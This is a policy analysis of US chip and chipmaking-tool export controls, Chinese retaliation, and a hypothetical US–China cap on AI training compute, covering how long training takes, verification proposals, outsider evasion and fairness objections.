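In early December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the bill in the annual defence act, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had softened one provision so that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines, rather than being banned from servicing them. Congress still had to pass the defence act.

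### Pressure from Beijing

China can punish suppliers for obeying the controls. In April 2026 it issued regulations that let officials freeze foreign companies' assets, restrict their trade and fine them if they help carry out foreign laws that Beijing considers improperly extraterritorial. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes heavy penalties for companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could therefore break Chinese law by obeying American law, much as Dresser France faced conflicting demands from the American and French governments in 1982.

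This changes the earlier condition for deterrence, under which a seller breaks a restriction if its gain G exceeds pL, the expected punishment. If China punishes obedience with probability q and costs the company M, the seller now breaks the restriction when

G + qM > pL

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forbidden sales would earn the company $1 billion in profit and that American punishment would cost it $10 billion. The company obeys if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 10%. If it also sees a 50% chance that China will punish it for obeying, costing it $2 billion, it obeys only if it thinks the chance of American punishment is above 20%.

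Beijing also controls minerals that the chip industry needs. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their rules, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips and optics. It banned exports of both metals to the United States in December 2024, one day after BIS issued its new tool controls, but later suspended the ban. IO+ reports that observers expect further limits on raw materials if the MATCH Act passes.

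Mineral controls hurt many companies that have nothing to do with chipmaking tools, and these companies may press their governments to relax the tool controls. But mineral controls also encourage other countries to open mines and refineries, just as American controls encourage China to build its own tools.

### Do uneven controls just help rivals?

American toolmakers have a good case that they bear more of the cost of the controls. By 2024 only 1.5% of their worldwide revenue came from Chinese companies that were restricted at the time, compared with 9% for ASML and Tokyo Electron. If a restricted fab can buy an equivalent Japanese machine, the American company loses the sale with little gain in security.

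The industry argues more broadly that even equal controls would help Chinese rivals. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that limiting its sales would make China develop competing machines faster. Sales in China also help pay for the research that keeps Western companies ahead. Bernstein, a broker, estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of their home market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

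Defenders of the controls answer that China was trying to replace foreign tools long before 2022. A 2015 Chinese roadmap called for domestic immersion lithography by 2025 and EUV by 2030. The committee also doubts that China's toolmakers could absorb much more money than the state already gives them. It quotes ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, saying that if China were excluded, "the fabs would be built somewhere else", so toolmakers would eventually recover the demand.

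The growth of Chinese toolmakers doesn't settle the dispute. Their market share was already rising before the controls, from 6% in 2020, and seems to have risen somewhat faster afterwards. That fits the industry's warning, but the Chinese state was also spending heavily at the time. Most of the growth was outside lithography.

There is better evidence that the controls have limited advanced production. The American government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while American companies were expected to deploy over 14 million AI chips in the United States. Another estimate put Huawei's output as high as 800,000, still far below the American figure. Industry insiders estimate that about 40% of the advanced chips China makes with DUV machines are usable, compared with the usual 80%, so each usable chip takes roughly twice as much machine time.

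The tool controls aren't the only constraint on China's AI chip production, because China is also short of the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. Still, its advanced fabs have been held back most by the lack of EUV machines, which the Netherlands has never let ASML sell to China and which no supplier outside the three countries can provide. The industry's complaint about lost revenue is most convincing for etching, deposition and cleaning tools, because Chinese buyers already have Japanese or domestic alternatives.

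## A possible US–China agreement on AI compute

American controls on chips and chipmaking tools are part of a policy of staying ahead of China. A compute agreement would instead limit both countries' computing power, and each would worry about what third countries were doing. As of early December 2026, the two governments had not announced any such limit, so the cap examined here is hypothetical.

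### The dialogue and the incident channel

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that American and Chinese officials had just held their first dialogue on AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington the same day. A White House fact sheet then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence" (quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). The two countries also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

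On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Either government could use the channel to warn the other of a serious incident. A week later, there was still no public explanation of who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

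Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). However, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

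On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). The day before, he had told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). The two statements are compatible if he wants an arrangement between the two countries and no wider treaty, which would leave every other state outside the arrangement.

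None of these steps limits compute. Bessent described the channel as a way for each side to report incidents involving its own models, and no public statement extends it to data centres or developers in third countries. The two governments still disagree about chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against America's November rule on remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

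### How long it takes to reach a cap

Suppose the two countries banned any training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This limit is in the middle of the range of existing proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which set hard ceilings on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

The time a developer needs to reach the cap is

T = C / (N × r)

where C is the total number of operations, N is the number of chips and r is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common format for training, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. A reasonable value for r is 4×10¹⁴. With 100,000 chips, T is then 10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 4×10¹⁴), or 2.5 million seconds, which is about 29 days.

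Researchers also keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Nobody knows how fast this will continue, but suppose the improvement is threefold a year. After two years, a developer would need only one-ninth of the compute, about 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP, to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today:

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach the same capability two years later |
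|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | 12 days | 1.3 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3.2 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 32 days |
| 750 | Over ten years | 14 months |

The top row shows the number of chips that smugglers allegedly moved into China, and the bottom row shows roughly how many a data centre abroad may rent to Chinese companies before its supplier needs an American licence. The table assumes that clusters of every size are equally efficient.

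### Why a fixed cap loosens

A cap that stays at 10²⁶ FLOP becomes more permissive every year as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, then after two years a developer who obeyed the cap could train a model that would need 9×10²⁶ FLOP today. The signatories would have slowed the growth of compute, but AI would still improve.

They could keep the permitted capability constant by lowering the cap to about 3.3×10²⁵ after one year and 1.1×10²⁵ after two. To do this, they would need to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, which is difficult when companies keep their best methods secret. After two years, the right cap would be a quarter of the original if algorithms improved twofold a year, but one twenty-fifth if they improved fivefold.

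Lowering the cap restrains the signatories but does nothing to outsiders, and meanwhile more outsiders can reach the level that the cap was supposed to prevent. The number of H100s needed to reach today's 10²⁶ capability in one year of training falls quickly:

| Years from now | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 7,900 |
| 1 | About 2,600 |
| 2 | About 880 |
| 3 | About 290 |

Small clusters are also harder to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, because it uses around 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for a building of its size. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. A patient developer could therefore reach 10²⁶ FLOP with a cluster slightly too small for satellites to find reliably.

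These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the data centre. If someone is, *How to Catch a GPU* finds that inspectors can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A site with 100,000 chips could reach the cap in a month.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the cap. If the signatories mainly want to avoid falling behind each other, an outsider that reaches today's level in three years is little threat, since they will be more advanced by then. But if they think a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is dangerous in anyone's hands, for instance because it could help terrorists make a weapon, the agreement will have failed even if the outsider takes three years to train one.

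### Who could defeat the cap

No cap exists yet, so the motives described below are conjecture, though the way some of these actors have behaved under the existing controls offers a guide.

The companies that supply chips and tools would profit from selling to outsiders. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML makes the EUV machines. Most of these companies are in places that a US–China agreement would not bind. The cap also limits training runs, not sales, so a supplier could lawfully equip an outsider that then trained above the cap.

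Suppliers would have a stronger motive if the cap reduced orders from American and Chinese customers. The reduction might be small, because companies also need chips to run finished models for their users. The main obstacle is the suppliers' dependence on American technology, which gives Washington some control over their exports. But the Dutch government, which already opposes the MATCH Act, would probably want a say before enforcing a bargain between Washington and Beijing.

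A developer in a signatory country could get around the cap by renting 100,000 chips in a host state for a month or two. Malaysia and its neighbours, which already rent chips to Chinese customers, might then attract American customers too.

A host would take a large risk, because it needs American permission for future chips and could not easily hide a site of that size. Several small sites would be easier to hide. Ten data centres that each rented out 750 H100s could reach 10²⁶ operations in just over a year if they could be used together to train one model. The American rule already adds up the chips in linked data centres, and a compute agreement would have to do the same.

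Trump may change host states' incentives. KJZZ reports that on 20 November he announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centres abroad. If he imposed them, there would be fewer chips in host states, but those states would also risk losing fewer American tenants if they accepted Chinese ones.

A rival power such as Russia might want to catch up while the agreement limited the US and China, or to keep them suspicious of each other. The chips would not be especially expensive. Buying 7,900 H100s would cost around $250 million, at the price of about $31,000 each implied by The Information's allegations about smuggling into China. The building, electricity and staff would be extra. Getting the chips would be harder, because the American controls cover Russia and no supplier outside those controls makes equivalent chips in quantity. Russia could try to provoke distrust much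 more cheaply, for instance by leaking forged evidence of a secret Chinese data centre. There is no evidence that it plans to do either. France or India might also train models up to or beyond the cap, without any hostile aim, to have an AI industry of their own.

An AI company could move its researchers to a country outside the agreement, train a better model than its competitors were allowed to, and sell access to customers everywhere. A cap on training alone would not forbid those customers from buying it. The signatories could ban the use of such models, much as the ozone treaty restricted imports of refrigerators containing CFCs. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that testing a public AI product doesn't reveal its training history. A company that relocated would still need chips, however, and its researchers might not want to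 move.

A developer abroad could go further and publish its model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that anyone needs to run the model. Nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. The main obstacle is that the developer would be giving away something expensive. A training run at the cap takes about 69 million H100-hours, or roughly $140 million if an H100 rents for $2 an hour. A government might pay that for prestige or influence. Two years later, the same capability would cost about $15 million, which a wealthy individual could afford.

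Publishing a model that complies with the cap could also help outsiders exceed it. Suppose a Chinese or American company trains a model with 9×10²⁵ FLOP and publishes it. An outsider could train it with another 5×10²⁵ FLOP and have a model above the cap while supplying only about a third of the total compute. China has encouraged this kind of openness. The Daily Jagran reports that Xi has proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies. An agreement could count the original model's compute as part of any later training run, but this rule would bind only the signatories.

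### What the proposals ask of non-members

Most published proposals concentrate on how the members would check one another. They deal with outsiders by keeping chips away from them, by inspecting the chips they have, or both. The table includes the draft superintelligence treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit:

| Proposal | What it would require of outsiders | What it leaves unsolved |
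|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Access to chips or staff, for most of its methods | Who does the checking and how to stop a violator |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Inspection or remote location checks wherever there are many AI chips, with export controls to keep that number of countries small | A state that already has chips and refuses |
| *How to Catch a GPU* | Control of any group of chips large enough for a violation | Sovereignty and the response to a violation |
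| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Join, or lose access to the most advanced chips | Existing chips, and large states that hold out |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Join, or lose access to members' chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing | Outsiders that already have enough chips |

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification for AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. The layers are security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Participating governments must also constrain the companies on their territory.

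A state that hosts data centres but has not signed the agreement can refuse to let anyone attach a device or interview an engineer. Verification would then depend mainly on intelligence gathering, which Baker and colleagues think may be possible without the other side's consent. They warn that its effectiveness is unclear and that third parties would find its results hard to check. The host state could also doubt the results, especially if they came from a government that wanted to restrict the host's industry.

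*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* relies more on tracking chips through the supply chain than on finding secret data centres. Export controls help by limiting how many countries have large numbers of chips, so fewer governments need to cooperate. The agreement would therefore depend on a policy that countries outside it resent. The controls also come late for countries such as Malaysia, which have already imported large numbers of chips. Most of the verification methods the paper lists still need years of research.

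*How to Catch a GPU* starts from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be controlled, whoever owns it. It divides the work into preventing violations at monitored sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Members would normally refuse to send chips or chipmaking equipment outside the system, and would halt production at any factory that nobody could track.

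Of the eight proposals compared, only MIRI's draft treaty restricts non-members' access to cloud computing. This is a serious gap in the other seven, because a ban on exporting chips achieves little against a non-member that can rent the same chips remotely from a member.

MIRI's draft also has the strictest limits. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP, and it requires monitoring of clusters with more than 16 H100s. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, and satellites would probably not detect it. The draft therefore needs the cooperation of many more countries than a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would, including countries with no plans to build frontier AI.

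Belfield's plan would probably work best on states that have few chips and want many. Each new member would also give the remaining states more reason to join, as in the ozone treaty. But a state that had already stockpiled chips could wait for years, and the precedent of India's exception from the nuclear suppliers' rules would encourage that state to wait.

### A ban on transfers and hosting

The signatories could promise not to supply non-members with chips, chipmaking tools or large amounts of rented computing power. They would also have to stop their own developers from training above the cap in a non-member's data centres. Otherwise, a Chinese or American company could avoid the cap by training its models in a non-member country such as Thailand.

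A general promise not to circumvent the cap would be easier to negotiate but would lead to arguments over every sale, as the one in SALT II did. A clear ban would have to list the chips and the amount of computing power it covered, and include a rule for existing arrangements, such as American cloud companies' data centres in allied countries. China would face a similar problem with the shared BRICS platform, because a strict ban on hosting would stop it from offering large training runs to countries it wanted to help.

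The two countries could not make this ban complete by themselves. The United States would have to persuade or compel Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to follow it. China would have to restrain Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, whose exports may grow as their production grows.

### Chips in return for inspection

A complete ban penalizes countries outside the agreement that only want to use AI to run hospitals or translate documents. The signatories could instead sell chips to any country that kept them in registered data centres and admitted inspectors. Baker and colleagues argue that checking how exported chips are used could replace some of the current bans on whole countries and give American companies more revenue.

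The inspectors would record the chips' serial numbers on delivery, count the chips regularly, and check that their power use and workloads matched what the operator had declared. A country could accept these inspections without joining the agreement, which might suit a government that did not want to endorse a deal between Washington and Beijing.

A country outside the agreement could also collect chips for several years and then expel the inspectors. To have enough time to respond, the signatories would have to limit how many chips each outsider could have. The limit that guarantees a warning time of T is N = C / (r × T), where C is the amount of computation the signatories want to prevent and r is the rate at which each chip computes. For 180 days of warning, the limit is about 16,000 H100s at today's level of efficiency, and about 1,800 after two years if efficiency triples each year.

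Many countries would find even the higher limit too small for their ordinary needs. The lower limit would mean taking chips back from countries that had followed the rules. The signatories might prefer to rely on chips that stop working without a regularly renewed licence, but some of the security this needs does not exist yet. Buyers would also be giving a foreign government the power to shut down their data centres.

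### An escalator

The naval treaties let parties exceed their limits when an outsider's shipbuilding required it. A compute agreement could likewise allow a higher cap if an outsider trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This might reassure signatories that they would not be held to the limit while an outsider overtook them.

The clause's trigger is hard to define. If the trigger were an outsider's capacity to reach the cap within 180 days, about 16,000 H100s would be enough, and several non-members probably already have more, so the clause would apply from the first day. If the trigger were an actual training run above the cap, the signatories would need evidence of what happened inside a data centre whose owner has no duty to tell them. Japan's silence about its battleships created the same problem in 1938.

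A more basic objection is that a larger battleship restores the balance with an outsider's larger battleship, but if AI above the cap is dangerous in itself, training another such model adds to the danger. An escalator therefore makes sense when the signatories mainly fear losing a military or economic lead. If they mainly fear accidents or loss of control, the clause should first commit them to act together against the outsider's project, for example by cutting its supplies, and allow a temporary increase in the cap only if that fails.

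### Investigation before retaliation

If one signatory found signs of a secret training run, it would have to decide whether its partner was cheating, had lost control of a company, or had been framed with forged evidence. Kydd and Walter's model suggests that China would be more likely than the US to be wrongly accused of cheating, because its government has a reputation for controlling what happens on its territory. A joint investigation would give the accused government a chance to show that an outsider was responsible.

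The incident channel is an obvious place for the first message. The agreement could then require the accuser to share its evidence, let experts from both governments examine the chips and their purchase records, and forbid retaliation until the experts had reported. Serial numbers could help, since Gigabyte used them to trace the rack in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia.

An investigation is only useful if it finishes before the suspected training run does. A cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches the cap in 29 days, so a 30-day inquiry could end after the model was finished. The accused country should therefore have to pause the suspected cluster while the experts work. However, this would let someone keep a competitor's data centre idle by making repeated false reports. A minimum standard of evidence and a short limit on each pause would reduce the damage.

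These rules don't bind non-members. If the suspected cluster were in Indonesia, investigators would need Indonesia's permission to enter. The signatories could make such access a condition of selling chips to Indonesia, which is one reason to combine inspection with supply.

### Seats for other states

Supplier and host states would bear much of the burden of the agreement, so they have a reasonable claim to help write it. They also have information the signatories need, such as customs records and the names of data-centre customers.

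The difficulty is deciding how much power to give suppliers and hosts. If each had a veto, it could demand concessions before any change to the cap, and the cap would need to change often as algorithms improved. Consultation without a vote is quicker, but it didn't win over the Iran deal's opponents. As a compromise, the United States and China could let suppliers and hosts vote on rules for trade and inspection in those countries, while deciding their own limits between themselves. This would not satisfy a state that wanted to build frontier AI, because it would object to the limit itself.

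### Should two powers police everyone else?

The main objection is that the United States and China would be deciding how far every other country may develop. They would reach the frontier first, then keep others from reaching it. Their companies would keep the best models and most of the chips, while others would have to ask permission to buy hardware. Xi made a version of this complaint in July, when he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran.

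Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can be abused to steal secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power. An inspector checking a foreign data centre's compliance may also learn other details of its work.

Supporters of a compute agreement have several replies:

- The cap would bind the two leaders as well, and it would affect them first. A country with a small AI industry would lose nothing it currently does.
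- If a very capable AI escaped human control or helped someone start an epidemic, countries that had no part in building it would suffer too. They therefore gain from restraint by the leaders.
- The signatories could share the benefits, for instance by giving other countries access to their best models. Baker and colleagues discuss how a recipient could check that it was getting the model it had been promised.
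- Safeguards could limit the inspectors' power. They could look only at large clusters, use methods that keep code and data confidential, and need several parties' approval before any enforcement.

The first reply is fair for a cap of 10²⁶ today, which affects only a few developers, but it weakens as the cap falls. At MIRI's threshold of 16 chips, inspectors would be interested in universities and medium-sized companies worldwide. The second reply depends on how likely such disasters are, which experts dispute. A government that thinks the danger is small will see the cap as protection for its competitors.

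Sharing models helps with inequality but leaves other countries dependent on suppliers that could cut them off. The safeguards are more convincing if other states also take part in approving enforcement, because otherwise the "several parties" approving it would be only the United States and China, the two governments that most outsiders are worried about.

### Are chips easier to control than uranium?

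Nuclear suppliers had to worry about many possible producers, including a small Malaysian workshop that made centrifuge parts for Libya. A workshop like that could not make a modern AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a secret factory for frontier chips as infeasible today, because it would have to be too large and complex. It predicts that the supply chain will stay concentrated in the coming years.

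With the cooperation of ASML, TSMC and the memory makers, an agreement could track almost all new chips, and could even stop production if the tracking failed. The nuclear suppliers never had this much control, but a refusal by any one of these companies would also do more damage than a refusal by a single nuclear supplier.

Chips are harder to control once they leave the factory. Bomb-grade uranium has few civilian uses, but companies buy AI chips by the million for lawful work. Customers can use them from another continent, and a chip that trains a forbidden model looks the same as one that answers questions for an online shop. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count by the research organisation Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could identify which companies owned 15.7 million of them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, but the paper estimates that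 around a million would remain unaccounted for.

Controls on new chips will not affect existing ones, though these will gradually wear out. Until then, an outsider needs to obtain only a small share of them. If all 20.2 million chips were as fast as an H100, about one in 2,500 would be enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, one in 69,000 would be enough for the same capability after three years.

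The supply chain could therefore stay concentrated for a decade but lose much of its value for enforcement within a few years. China's progress in making its own tools matters less under this agreement than under the American controls, because China would be a party. The greater risk is that an outsider will need only a small number of chips. By the third year, it would need about 290 H100s. These would fill four racks of the size that Gigabyte traced to Shanghai, and the chips in that rack are faster than H100s.
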